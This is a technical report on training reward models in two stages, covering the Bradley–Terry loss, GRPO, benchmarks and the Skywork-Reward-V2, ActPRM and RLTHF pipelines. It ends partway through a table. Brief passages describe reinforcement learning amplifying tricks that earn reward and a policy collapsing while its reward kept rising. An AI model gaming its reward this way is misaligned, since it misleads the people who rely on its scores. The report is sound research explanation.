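# Two-stage reward-model training: a cold start followed by refinement on selected preference data

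## What a reward model is and why train one in two stages

A reward model scores another model's outputs. The score stands in for a judgement that nobody can write down as a formula, such as whether an answer is helpful, and developers use it mainly to train language models. In the best-known setting, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model being trained, called the policy, writes answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. In *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models*, Zhong, Shen and colleagues (2025) also describe using reward models to choose data for fine-tuning and to rank several finished answers so that the user sees only the best one.

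Developers usually train a reward model in a single run on one set of comparisons. Several designs from 2025 and 2026 instead split training into two stages. The first, called the cold start, gives the model basic competence, often from a small set of examples. The second refines the model on more data, or on examples chosen because the model still gets them wrong.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry loss

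A reward model is trained on preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, two answers, and a label for the better answer. The label only compares the two answers, so a pair can be useful even when both are wrong, as Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF. Annotators often mark how strongly they prefer one answer on a scale of five or eight points, but developers usually reduce this to a binary choice before training. Some pairs need no annotator. In mathematics, for example, a developer can pair a correct solution with an incorrect one.

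Most reward models learn from such pairs through the Bradley–Terry loss, which takes its name from two statisticians who published the underlying model of paired comparisons in 1952. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, gives the standard form. The model assigns each answer a score, and only the difference *d* between the preferred answer's score and the other's matters:

probability that the preferred answer wins = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

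loss = −ln(probability)

Suppose the preferred answer scores 1.2 and the other 0.4. Then *d* is 0.8, the predicted probability of the annotator's choice is about 0.69, and the loss is about 0.37. If the annotator had chosen the other answer, the probability would have been about 0.31 and the loss about 1.17, and the gradient on each score would have been more than twice as large. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same loss because it depends only on the difference between them, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with another.

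The formula also helps explain why a selective second stage is appealing. Once the model scores the preferred response five points above the other, the loss on that pair falls below 0.01, and further training on it changes the model very little. Most of the training signal comes from pairs the model still ranks wrongly. But mislabeled pairs also produce a large loss, so the loss alone can't be used to separate them from correctly labeled pairs the model hasn't learned yet.

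### Scalar, generative and process reward models

A scalar reward model outputs one number per answer. Developers typically build one by taking a language model, adding a small layer that turns its final internal state into a score, and training the whole model with the Bradley–Terry loss.

A generative reward model keeps the language model's ability to write. It reads the prompt and one or more answers, writes an assessment, and ends with a score or verdict. People can check the assessment, and writing it lets the model work through the problem before it gives the score or verdict. Generating this text also makes each judgement slower and more expensive.

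Process reward models judge each step of a solution, while most others judge only the finished answer, so they can catch a solution that reaches the right result through a faulty step. Zhong and colleagues count expensive annotation and the difficulty of saying what makes an intermediate step good among the main drawbacks of these models. A process reward model can also belong to either of the other two kinds, since it may return bare numbers or written comments.

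### GRPO and the frozen reference policy

A generative reward model can itself be trained with reinforcement learning to judge preference pairs. The simplest reward is 1 if the model's verdict matches the label and 0 if not. Many second stages use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes a group of assessments for each pair, say eight. The algorithm makes assessments that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely. If five of the eight reach the right verdict, those five become more likely and the other three less likely. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so the verdicts provide no learning signal for that pair.

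Reinforcement learning can also damage a model, because it makes any behavior that earns reward more common, including tricks. Training usually guards against this by subtracting a KL penalty from the reward. The penalty grows as the model's output distribution moves away from that of a reference policy, which is a frozen copy of a model, and a coefficient sets the penalty's weight. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an RLHF set-up in which the reference policy is the model before reinforcement learning, in the hope that the penalty will preserve abilities from earlier training.

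### Reasons for a second stage

The most obvious reason to train a reward model in two stages is the cost of human preference data. Lambert puts a smaller contract at about $500,000, delivered over about six weeks, and expects teams to throw out a larger share of the early batches. At that price, it makes sense to label a modest set carefully and then add labels only where they will change the model, which is the idea behind active selection. Zhong and colleagues cite earlier work that chose queries by expected information gain or by entropy, a measure of how undecided the current model is.

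Active selection requires a model whose uncertainty reflects how difficult a pair is to judge. A new scalar reward model starts with a scoring layer that has learned nothing about preferences. It may assign a pair a probability of 0.5 because of its initial weights, even if the pair is easy to judge, so choosing pairs by its uncertainty would be effectively random. Probabilities near 0.5 begin to identify close comparisons only after some training.

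Another argument for a cold start applies to generative reward models. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, recommends supervised training before reinforcement learning when a base model does poorly on the task, because a model that never produces a correct output never receives a reward. This argument needs some adjustment for judging pairs, since a judge that guesses is right half the time and will receive rewards as long as a program can read its verdicts. A cold start can still teach the judge to use a readable format and to give reasons that bear on the verdict.

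*Writing-Zero* (2025), for example, used a cold start to train a model to judge pairs of creative texts. The team drew 1,000 pairs, presented each in both orders, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write the assessments. Claude chose the first text about 60% of the time, so the team kept a pair only if the verdict agreed with the label in both orders. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-32B-Base for one pass on the remaining 500 pairs, or 1,000 examples, to reduce instability early in reinforcement learning. *CE-RM* (2026) also starts from a small set of assessments by a stronger model, Qwen3-Max, and reuses the same data in its reinforcement-learning stage. Each cold-start example contains only one of the two answers to keep the label from leaking.

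There is less direct evidence that the cold start is necessary. In training curves reported in *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization* (2026), reward rose steadily with a cold start but not without one. But the model trained there wrote summaries of users' preferences and was not a reward model. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial counterexample. It started reinforcement learning from Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, and before that training the larger model already picked the preferred answer in 74.1% of pairs from HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences. A model that has been through general post-training may already have had its cold start, whereas Writing-Zero began from a base model that had not.

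Lai and colleagues also found a weakness in rewarding the verdict alone. They used Gemini 3 Pro to check whether correct verdicts rested on sound reasons. When they rewarded the 14-billion-parameter model only for its verdicts, its accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of correct verdicts with unsound reasons also rose, from 40.0% to 46.9%. That share hardly changed for the 8-billion-parameter model. Reinforcement learning can evidently make verdicts more accurate without improving the reasoning behind them, which is some reason to teach good assessments first.

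### Three uses of the first-stage model

The second stage can use the cold-start model to initialize its weights, to select preference data, or to serve as a frozen reference. A design may use the model in more than one of these roles, and published descriptions do not always distinguish them.

As starting weights, the first-stage model is simply where training resumes. Writing-Zero does this. Whatever the small set taught comes along, including its biases.

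As a selector, the model determines which later examples to label, keep or correct. For example, one filter in the second stage of *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) keeps a pair unchanged if the best reward model so far gives the existing label a probability above 0.5, and sends the rest to a language model for a new judgement. The final model need not inherit the selector's weights, since a team could select data with one model and train a new one on it. The characteristic failure is that a wrong label passes the filter when the selector makes the same mistake.

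When the first-stage model serves as a frozen reference, the second stage penalizes departures from it. The penalty applies to every departure, so it can discourage corrections of first-stage errors. Standard RLHF already uses the same fine-tuned model as both the policy's starting weights and the reference. A scalar reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss produces no text whose distribution could drift, so the usual form of this penalty applies to generative reward models.

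### What the benchmarks measure

Published designs mostly report accuracy on a few public benchmarks. RewardBench, the first of these, contains pairs of answers in four categories (chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning) and measures how often a reward model prefers the right one. Guessing scores 50%. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is harder. Most items have one good answer and three bad ones, so guessing scores 25%, and the 1,865 prompts cover factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, focus and "ties", where several answers are equally right. Leading models scored at least 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench.

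*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) covers 49 scenarios from real user queries and has over 18,000 pairs. It also tests whether a model ranks one winner above every loser on a list. Its labels come from GPT-4's scores. Human annotators agreed with the labels about 75% of the time on helpfulness and 78% on harmlessness, so a high RMB score partly measures agreement with GPT-4.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether style misleads a reward model. In one example, a reward model of the time gave 4.48 to a correct short explanation of Schrödinger's cat, 4.47 to a version made false by changing one word, and 4.66 to a longer false version. The benchmark pairs right and wrong answers in concise, detailed and formatted versions, and its "hard" accuracy covers the cases where the wrong answer has the more attractive style. *JudgeBench* (2024) focuses on factual and logical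 correctness in difficult questions. According to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), it has 350 pairs and presents each in both orders to offset position bias.

These numbers are a good guide to how well a reward model picks the best of several finished answers, but they don't measure what happens when a policy trains against it. Across 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between RewardBench 2 scores and results when each model chose among 16 candidates. The link was much weaker for reinforcement learning. They trained policies with 17 reward models, and those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similarly good policies when the reward model and policy came from the same model family. When the families differed, even top-scoring reward models often failed to help.

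Razin and colleagues offer one explanation. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. They prove that if a reward model ranks everything correctly but gives nearly equal scores to the answers a particular policy tends to write, that policy will improve very slowly. The policy can improve faster with a less accurate reward model whose scores for those answers are further apart.

Errors also differ in their effects. Suppose a policy often writes a mediocre answer and rarely the best one. Rewarding the mediocre answer accurately can draw the policy towards it and stall progress, while a reward model that wrongly marks it down speeds up progress. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove this for a simplified policy in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. They also trained four small language models with 13 reward models each. The correlation between a reward model's ranking accuracy and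 the policy's improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. One limitation is that the experiment used another reward model to stand in for the true preferences, though the pattern held when a GPT model judged the results instead.

Lai and colleagues compared two generative reward models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, that scored within a point of each other on three benchmarks. The same starting policy kept improving when trained with Qwen3-14B but collapsed when trained with RRM-32B, even as its reward kept rising. On HelpSteer3, 59.0% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had unsound reasons, compared with 40.0% for Qwen3-14B. This is only one pair of models, and they differ in more than their reasons. Still, a gain of a point or two on a benchmark is weak evidence that a second stage has produced a reward model that trains policies better.

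### What a fair test holds fixed

Suppose a reward model is trained on 10,000 pairs, then on 40,000 more that the first-stage model selected from a large pool. The final model will probably beat the first-stage model, but that doesn't show whether the two-stage order helped, because the final model was trained on five times as much data.

A fair test therefore compares two-stage training with a single run over the same 50,000 pairs in shuffled order. If the single run does as well, the order did not help, though the selection may have.

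The total number of updates must match too, because extra training can help by itself. Lambert says a single pass over the data is the most common practice, to avoid overfitting, but eight of the eighteen best reward models in one comparison by Malik and colleagues were trained for two passes. A design that reuses first-stage examples in the second stage implicitly adds some of this extra training.

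Crediting an improvement to the selection rule requires a random-selection baseline, which uses the same two stages but draws the 40,000 pairs at random from the same pool and labels them in the same way. Without this baseline, the improvement could be one that any 40,000 pairs from the pool would have produced.

Training data is also harder to count for generative reward models. Their cold-start sets often contain written assessments by a stronger model, as in Writing-Zero and CE-RM, and these carry far more information than a label. A single-stage model trained on the same pairs without the assessments has less to learn from, so if it performs worse, the missing assessments may be the whole reason.

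## Skywork-Reward-V2: a seed model finds its errors, then filters millions of pairs

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, the first-stage model selects training data. A team at the AI company Skywork built the pipeline to clean up public preference data and later presented it at the ICLR 2026 conference as *Human-AI Curation Synergy*. The pipeline prepares data in two stages. Stage 1 combines human and language-model labels to produce about a million preference pairs. Stage 2 uses the reward models from Stage 1 to filter tens of millions more, without further human labels.

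The team had good reason to distrust the public data. They trained a reward model on each of the popular public preference datasets, and another on all of them together. The combined model averaged 68.9 across seven benchmarks, slightly below the 69.4 of the best model trained on a single dataset. The seven benchmarks are the five described above plus two parts of a benchmark called PPE, one made of human votes on chatbot answers and the other of questions with checkable answers.

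They still used public pairs, partly because generating new answers to the collected prompts cost too much at this scale. Their pool, SynPref-40M, holds 40 million pairs from more than 40 sources on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets. In over 99% of the pairs, a language model wrote at least some of the text. The pairs already had labels, so the researchers had to work out which labels to trust.

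### Stage 1: gold and silver labels

The seed set came from the company's previous reward models. For those models, *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) had cut public data down to 80,000 pairs. Language models first wrote a short description of each pair in the pool, giving the type of task, whether the preference was objective, how controversial it was, what qualities a good answer should have, and how to judge that particular pair. People who checked 500 of these descriptions agreed with the task type 96% of the time and with the objectivity rating 87%.

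Annotators then consulted the description as they labeled some of the pairs. They could use search engines and leading language models, and for code they had a model run the program, but they had to make the final decision themselves. If they couldn't tell which answer was better, they dropped the pair. They prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs, so the human labels lean towards cases with a clear answer. The team calls these human-checked pairs gold data.

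Fewer than 20 people did the work over about nine months. They produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week, at an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 each. That pace would yield roughly 100,000 labels, although the team gives only an upper limit of 500,000 human-verified pairs. At $0.70 each, 100,000 labels would cost about $70,000, far less than the $500,000 Lambert gives for a smaller commercial contract. Some of the annotators were the paper's own authors, who received no extra pay for labeling.

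Language models labeled the rest of the Stage 1 data, which the team calls silver. The reward model trains on silver data, while the gold data shows where it goes wrong. Each of the eight iterations has three steps:

1. The team trains a scalar reward model on the silver data with the Bradley–Terry loss and keeps the checkpoint that ranks the most gold pairs correctly. This is the "best reward model".
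2. They look at how that model does on the gold pairs and fetch similar pairs from the unverified pool, taking more of them where the model did badly.
3. Several language models label the fetched pairs. The prompt includes up to eight similar gold pairs with their human labels as examples. Each language model answers several times, and the team combines the answers first within each model and then across models.

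The newly labeled pairs join the silver data, annotators add to the gold data, and the next iteration begins.

### How the retrieval rule works

The number of pairs to fetch depends on *p*, the probability that the current reward model assigns to the human annotator's choice on a gold pair:

if *p* ≤ 0.5, fetch 8 similar pairs

if *p* > 0.5, fetch 8(1 − *p*), rounded up

A gold pair that the model gets wrong therefore brings in eight new pairs, no matter how wrong the model was. If the model gets the pair right with *p* = 0.7, the formula gives 2.4, which rounds up to 3. At *p* = 0.95 it gives 0.4, which rounds up to 1. The number of new pairs drops sharply from eight at *p* = 0.5 to four at *p* = 0.51.

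Because of the rounding, even a confident correct prediction adds one pair. Suppose the model gets 200 of 1,000 gold pairs wrong and the other 800 right, each of those 800 with *p* = 0.9. The errors would add 1,600 pairs and the correct predictions 800, so a third of the new data would come from areas where the model already does well. This may help prevent forgetting, but it makes the rule less strictly error-driven than its name suggests.

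The rule measures errors only on pairs that people have checked, so a large error probably comes from the model and not from a wrong label. This is an advantage over picking pool pairs with a high loss, many of which may be mislabeled. Some other designs use disagreement within an ensemble of models instead, which needs no human labels at this step.

The rule has two weaknesses. It can find a problem only where the gold data has examples of it, and it measures similarity by the prompt and the written description, not the answers. If the model scores a wrong answer about tax law too highly because it is long and sounds confident, the rule will retrieve more questions about tax law, but their answers may not include a long, confident wrong one.

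### Stage 2: filtering by agreement

Stage 1 covers only about a million pairs, so the team uses two reward models to process the remaining tens of millions. One is the best model from Stage 1, which was trained on silver labels. The other, the gold reward model, was trained only on the human-checked pairs.

A pair stays in the dataset if its existing label agrees with the gold model and also with either the best model or a group of language-model judges. For example, if the label marks answer A as better and both reward models score A higher, the pair stays without going to the judges, which saves a great deal of money at this scale. If the gold model scores A higher but the best model scores B higher, the pair stays only if the judges choose A. If the gold model scores B higher, the pair goes into a discard pile.

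The filter kept 26 million of the 40 million pairs. The team then reversed the labels on the 14 million discarded pairs and trained on those too, reasoning that rejected labels are often backwards. An 8-billion-parameter model averaged 85.8 on the seven benchmarks with the 26 million pairs and 88.6 with all 40 million. The team describes the result as purely empirical because it lacked the resources to check the reversed pairs thoroughly, and it accepts that some discarded pairs had nothing wrong with them.

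The two stages choose data in nearly opposite ways. Stage 1 targets areas where the reward model fails, while Stage 2 mostly keeps pairs whose labels already match the reward models' predictions. Stage 2 is therefore closer to self-training, where a model's own predictions determine which labels a later model learns from, than to active selection in the usual sense.

### The finished reward models

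The team trained eight scalar reward models, with 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters, on the 26 million pairs. The strongest, built on Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 85.8, while the best earlier open model in the comparison averaged 73.8 with 70 billion parameters. On the "hard" part of RM-Bench, where the wrong answer has the more attractive style, the new model scored 86.5 and the older one 54.0.

The team also combined all the language models that did the labeling into a single judge and ran it on the same benchmarks. It averaged 86.0, almost the same as the 8-billion-parameter reward model. The combined judge did better on questions with checkable answers and worse on most of the others. Matching much larger judges with a small reward model is useful because the small model costs much less to run. But the match also means that strong labelers explain a large part of the reward model's performance,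 and another team that copied the pipeline with weaker labelers might not get the same result.

### Curated and uncurated data

To separate the effect of data quality from that of quantity, the team tracked reward-model scores through the pipeline, using an early version of the dataset with 16 million pairs. Each score comes from a reward model trained on all the data gathered up to that point. The averages below cover six benchmarks because RewardBench 2 did not exist yet.

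| Training data | Seed | Iteration 1 | Iteration 5 | Iteration 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels, no filtering | 70.0 | 70.5 | 72.5 | 72.2 |
| Filtered, with human guidance | 71.0 | 74.0 | 76.8 | 79.0 |
| Filtered, with human guidance, plus reversed discards | 73.0 | 77.0 | 82.0 | 83.0 |
| Filtered, without human guidance | 71.0 | 71.5 | 73.4 | 74.2 |
| Filtered, without human guidance, plus reversed discards | 70.5 | 71.0 | 72.8 | 74.5 |

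Uncurated data raised the score by only about two points over the eight iterations, and adding 12 million more uncurated pairs in Stage 2 produced a model no better than the seed model. With curated data, the largest gains came in Stage 2. Since the filtered sets are smaller than the unfiltered sets they came from, this is strong evidence that the improvement in Skywork's models doesn't come only from training on more pairs.

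Human guidance also made a large difference. In the runs without it, the best reward model kept the pairs whose labels matched its predictions, and language models relabeled the rest with no gold examples in their prompts. By iteration 8, these runs were 4.8 points behind the guided ones on filtered data, and 8.5 points behind with the reversed discards included. The team did not have the time or money to extend them into Stage 2.

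Reversing a label helps only if the original was wrong. With human guidance, adding the discarded pairs back with their labels reversed raised the score by 2 to 5.2 points at every stage. Without human guidance, the score changed by at most 0.8 points and usually fell, so the unguided filter was evidently discarding many correctly labeled pairs.

The team began by labeling data with models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and later added newer models that could search the web. Some of the improvement in later iterations may therefore come from better labelers rather than from a better reward model finding better data.

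The curves also can't show whether the retrieval rule works. The runs without human guidance used the same pairs that the full pipeline had collected at each iteration, and differed only in how the team filtered and labeled them. Testing the rule would require a baseline that selects pairs at random.

### What each component added

Rerunning nine months of annotation to test each component was not practical, so the team tested the components only in the first iteration. They started from the filtered seed data, added one component at a time, and measured the change in the average score.

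When language models labeled the new data on their own, the score rose 0.1 points, which the team thinks could be noise. With human curation, it rose 2.3 points over the seed model, and adaptive retrieval added another 0.9.

In this experiment, "adaptive retrieval" means fetching similar gold pairs to put in the labelers' prompts, not fetching pairs near the model's errors. The 0.9 points therefore measure the value of showing a language model relevant human decisions before asking for its own. The paper has no comparison between error-driven and random selection, so the most distinctive part of Stage 1 remains untested.

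A separate experiment looked at how the human annotators worked. The same people labeled three similar subsets of the data under different conditions:

| Annotation set-up | Average score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Seed model | 71.0 | – |
| Conversation and two answers only | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| With the written descriptions | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| Full protocol, with search and language models | 74.2 | +3.2 |

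Before the annotators started, the team trained a reward model on each subset, and the scores differed by up to 0.6 points. Differences between the subsets could therefore explain the 0.4-point gain from unaided annotation, but not the 3.2-point gain from the full protocol.

Two-thirds of that gain appeared only when annotators could use search engines and language models. The component results therefore support having people use these tools and decide the final label, but they don't show that people label better than language models. When the team had annotators relabel gold pairs without language-model tools, the annotators matched the gold label on 81% of objective pairs, while language models guided by human labels and retrieved examples matched it on 93%. That comparison somewhat favors the language models, since the gold labels came from annotators who had such tools, and the retrieved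 examples came from the same gold set.

These figures all come from a single iteration that began with a seed model scoring 71.0. They may not hold at iteration 8, when the reward model was much better and its remaining errors were presumably harder to find and label. Human labels could matter either more or less at that point.

### How well the filter chose

In Stage 2, the reward models could pass their own mistakes on to the final dataset. To check for this, the team asked people to judge random samples of the pairs that the filter had kept or reversed. The table shows how often the judges agreed with the filter's decision, along with the results for other reward models in the same role.

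| Reward model used as the filter | Kept pairs | Reversed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier Skywork model, 8 billion parameters | 69% | 57% |
| Earlier Skywork model, 27 billion parameters | 72% | 61% |
| Both earlier models | 71% | 60% |
| Best reward model from Stage 1 | 78% | 79% |
| Gold reward model | 84% | 88% |
| Best and gold reward models together | 86% | 92% |

Requiring two models to agree helps little by itself. The two earlier Skywork models did no better together than the larger one alone, probably in part because both learned from the company's earlier 80,000-pair collection and so tend to make the same mistakes. Combining the best and gold models, which learned from different labels, improved on the gold model alone by only 2 points on kept pairs and 4 on reversed pairs. Most of the filter's accuracy comes from the gold model, and so from the human-checked data.

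People still disagreed with 14% of the decisions to keep a pair. If that rate held for all 26 million, more than 3.6 million pairs would have a label that a human judge would reject. Many of these are probably close calls rather than errors, and the final reward models clearly work well despite them. But an agreement rate can't show whether the mistakes follow a pattern, such as consistently favoring a certain style. If they do, a larger dataset would only teach that pattern more thoroughly.

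### Training policies with the new reward models

Benchmark accuracy is a poor guide to how well a reward model trains a policy, so the downstream results matter more than their place in an appendix suggests. The team fine-tuned two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on example answers, then trained them by reinforcement learning against different reward models. The scores are averages over four chat benchmarks.

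| Reward model used in training | Llama policy | Qwen policy |
|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuning only) | 33.2 | 40.0 |
| Earlier Skywork model, 8 billion parameters | 31.6 | 45.9 |
| Earlier Skywork model, 27 billion parameters | 34.4 | 49.0 |
| New model, Qwen3-4B | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| New model, Llama-3.1-8B | 40.9 | 52.3 |

The new reward models produced better policies in both cases. With the earlier 8-billion-parameter reward model, the Llama policy was worse than before reinforcement learning. The best policies slightly outperformed the official instruction-tuned versions of the same language models, which scored 40.2 and 51.2.

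The Llama-based reward model gave the best results for training the Qwen policy too, which is more encouraging than Malik and colleagues' findings on mismatched model families would suggest. However, the comparison covers only two policies and four reward models, and the training prompts came from the team's own preference data, which may have favored the reward models trained on it.

The experiment shows that the new pipeline as a whole trains better policies than the previous one, but it doesn't isolate the effect of curation. The earlier reward models learned from about 80,000 pairs and the new ones from 26 million, and the curation method changed too. To measure curation's contribution, the team would also have had to train a policy against a reward model built on the uncurated pairs.

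### No released model continues from Stage 1

None of this evidence bears on the order of training. The team trained the released models on the curated data, starting directly from Llama and Qwen3 language models. It used the Stage 1 reward models only to choose that data, and describes no run that resumes from their weights. The released models are scalar, so there is no frozen reference.

For the annotation experiment, the team writes that "we begin from an RM trained on the filtered seed data". This could mean that they continued training the seed model, or only that they used its score as the baseline. Either way, the three annotation set-ups shared the same starting point, so the differences between them reflect the labels.

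Starting from a new model makes sense because the best reward model already agrees with the labels on most of the pairs that Stage 2's filter keeps. If training resumed from that model's weights, it would learn little from many of these pairs, while a new model can learn from all of them.

Training doesn't seem to need a head start, either. In one run on the early 16-million-pair version of the data, a preliminary 8-billion-parameter model outperformed the best previous open reward model after training on only 1.8% of the pairs, or about 290,000. A cold start could therefore do little to speed up early training, although it might still affect the model's final performance. Testing that would require a comparison with a model that resumed from Stage 1 weights.

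## ActPRM, RLTHF and filtered fine-tuning: three rules for choosing second-stage data

Skywork's retrieval rule needs human-checked pairs to find where a reward model goes wrong. Three other methods choose their data without them. ActPRM selects examples on which its reward model is uncertain, RLTHF selects pairs whose labels conflict with its reward model's predictions, and Filtered Reward Fine-Tuning selects pairs that resemble the policy's current outputs. ActPRM and RLTHF then collect new labels for the selected data, while Filtered Reward Fine-Tuning reuses the existing ones.

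### ActPRM: labeling what an ensemble is unsure about

ActPRM, introduced in *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), trains a process reward model for mathematics, which gives each step of a solution a probability of being correct. Training requires a label for every step up to the first wrong one. A strong reasoning model can supply these labels, but it generates about 1,900 tokens of analysis per solution. ActPRM therefore uses the reward model itself to select the solutions worth labeling.

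The reward model is an ensemble of small scoring layers, or heads, on top of one shared language model. Each head starts from different random weights, and a penalty discourages it from moving far from those starting weights, which helps keep the heads from all converging on the same answer. Accuracy stopped improving at about 32 heads.

For each step, the team takes the mean *μ* of the heads' probabilities and their standard deviation *σ*. A step counts as uncertain if either condition holds:

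max(*μ*, 1 − *μ*) < 0.95

*σ* > 0.005

The first condition catches steps where the heads are not confident on average. If they all give a probability of 0.80, the step counts as uncertain even though they agree. The second catches disagreement, so a step with a mean of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.01 also counts as uncertain. Using both conditions worked better than either alone.

One uncertain step, up to and including the first predicted error, is enough to send the whole solution for labeling. The training loop then runs as follows:

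1. The reward model scores a batch of unlabeled solutions.
2. The program drops every solution that has no uncertain step.
3. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, labels the rest.
4. The reward model trains on those labels and moves on to the next batch.

### An untrained start, then a trained one

The team ran ActPRM twice, and only the second run began with a trained reward model. The first began with Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a language model for mathematics, and added new, untrained heads for judging steps. The paper calls this a "cold start", but unlike this report, it uses the term to mean starting without a trained reward model. The rule presumably selects almost all the data at first and a smaller share as the heads are trained.

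The first run used 100,000 solutions. The team tested the model on ProcessBench, a benchmark that measures how well a model finds the first wrong step in a solution, if there is one. Its F1 score combines accuracy on flawed and correct solutions. With half the labels, ActPRM scored 67.3%, which matched the score from training on all of them and beat random selection by 3.3 points. Its final score was 68.0%, after using 62.5% of the labels.

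The comparison with random selection is not quite even. The random baseline is the full-data run measured partway through, which works as a random sample because the data was shuffled. But the published algorithm makes one update per batch, however few solutions pass the filter, so the active run had made more updates at the same number of labels. The team also chose the two thresholds by comparing 12 combinations on ProcessBench, although most of the other combinations beat the baseline too.

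In the second run, the model from the first run selected 563,030 of 1,061,763 new solutions, or 53% (the paper's abstract gives 60%). The team labeled these and continued training the same model on them. This is two-stage training in the full sense, since the first-stage model both selected the data and supplied the starting weights. The resulting model scored 75.0% on ProcessBench, compared with 74.3% for Universal-PRM and 73.5% for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the best earlier models of its size.

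The selected data also improved a model that was not used to select it. Continued training on the same solutions raised Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B's score from 73.5% to 76.0%.

A separate, more careful test compared selected with random data. Starting from the same first-run model, the team trained one copy on 256,000 of the selected solutions and another on 256,000 drawn at random from the whole pool. QwQ-32B labeled both sets. The copy trained on selected data scored consistently higher. About half of the random set would have passed the filter, so a comparison with only the rejected solutions might have shown a larger gap. The selected data also produced a higher training loss, which the team takes as a sign that it was harder and more informative, though noisier labels would also raise the loss.

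This is good evidence for the selection rule, but it doesn't show whether the order of training matters. Both copies had the same first stage, and the team did not train a model on all the labeled solutions in a single shuffled run.

### Where ActPRM's savings come from

Duan and colleagues say that ActPRM needed at most 20% of the labeling budget of earlier leading methods. Most of that saving comes from running the labeling model fewer times on each solution, rather than from active selection. Universal-PRM's developers ran it four times per solution, while ActPRM's ran it once. The number of labeled solutions differed by only 10%, with about 624,000 for ActPRM over its two runs and 690,000 for Universal-PRM.

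By the paper's formulas, ActPRM used about 1.2 billion tokens, or 23% of Universal-PRM's 5.3 billion. Labeling every solution in both of ActPRM's pools would still have used only 42% as many tokens as Universal-PRM, so selection roughly halved an already low total. ActPRM's share is even smaller when compared with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, at 6%, mainly because that model's developers also sampled eight continuations from every step.

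The choice of pool may matter more than how examples are selected from it. Training on the full pool of 100,000 solutions, each to a different problem, gave 67.3%, while training on PRM800K, a larger human-labeled set covering far fewer problems, gave 57.5%. This 9.8-point gap is about three times the 3.3 points that ActPRM gained over random selection, but it can't be attributed to problem variety alone because the labels also came from different sources.

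*Uncertainty-Based Methods for Automated Process Reward Data Construction and Output Aggregation* (2025) offers some independent support for selecting by uncertainty. A process reward model trained on 40,000 examples chosen this way beat one trained on 40,000 chosen by similarity. It also beat models trained on 200,000 to 500,000 automatically labeled examples, but those sets came from other projects and differed in more than how the examples were selected.

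### RLTHF: finding labels that look wrong

RLTHF, short for reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback, begins with a cheap label on every pair and uses people to correct the doubtful ones. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, tested it on HH-RLHF, which has 161,000 comparisons of chatbot answers, and TL;DR, which has 93,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. One iteration works like this:

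1. GPT-4o labels every pair, using a short description of the task and what makes a good answer.
2. The team trains a scalar reward model on these labels with the Bradley–Terry loss.
3. The reward model scores the same pairs. For each one, the team subtracts the score of the answer labeled worse from the score of the answer labeled better, then sorts the pairs from the largest gap to the smallest.
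4. The sorted gaps form a curve with two bends. Before the first bend, the "elbow", the gaps are large and the labels are probably right. After the second, the "knee", the gaps are small or negative and many labels are wrong.
5. If a gap is at least as far below zero as the elbow is above it, the program reverses the label without asking anyone. With the elbow at 3, this applies to gaps below −3.
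6. People begin labeling at that cut-off, working on pairs in the low-accuracy region after the knee.
7. The next training set contains four copies of each human-labeled pair, along with machine-labeled pairs from the reliable side of the knee. The program leaves out a margin of pairs nearest the knee, which is wide in early iterations and narrow later.

The team trains a new reward model on this set and returns to step 3. It appears to use the earlier model only to select data, as in Skywork's pipeline, so RLTHF doesn't test whether continuing to train that model would help.

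A reward model can be used to find likely errors in its own training labels because training favors patterns that hold across many pairs. If the more accurate summary is labeled better in most pairs, a pair labeled the other way will get a small or negative reward gap. This works as long as the errors are scattered. If GPT-4o consistently labeled longer answers as better, the reward model would learn that pattern, and the correct labels would look wrong. As a safeguard, people check a tiny sample of pairs with large gaps before the process continues.

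### How much human labeling RLTHF saved

The team measured how often the reward model picked the preferred answer in held-out pairs. On HH-RLHF, accuracy rose from 74.7% with GPT-4o's labels alone to 89.6% after people had labeled 6% of the full dataset. On TL;DR, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% after they had labeled 7%. The team worked on a random quarter of each dataset, so people labeled roughly a quarter of the pairs in that sample. The team then used the resulting reward models to label the full datasets, and new reward models trained on those labels reached 91.8% on HH-RLHF and 89.6% on TL;DR.

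They also trained language models on the finished labels with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred each trained model's answers to those of the model before DPO.

| Source of the labels | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
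| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human labels on every pair | 55.7% | 60.2% |

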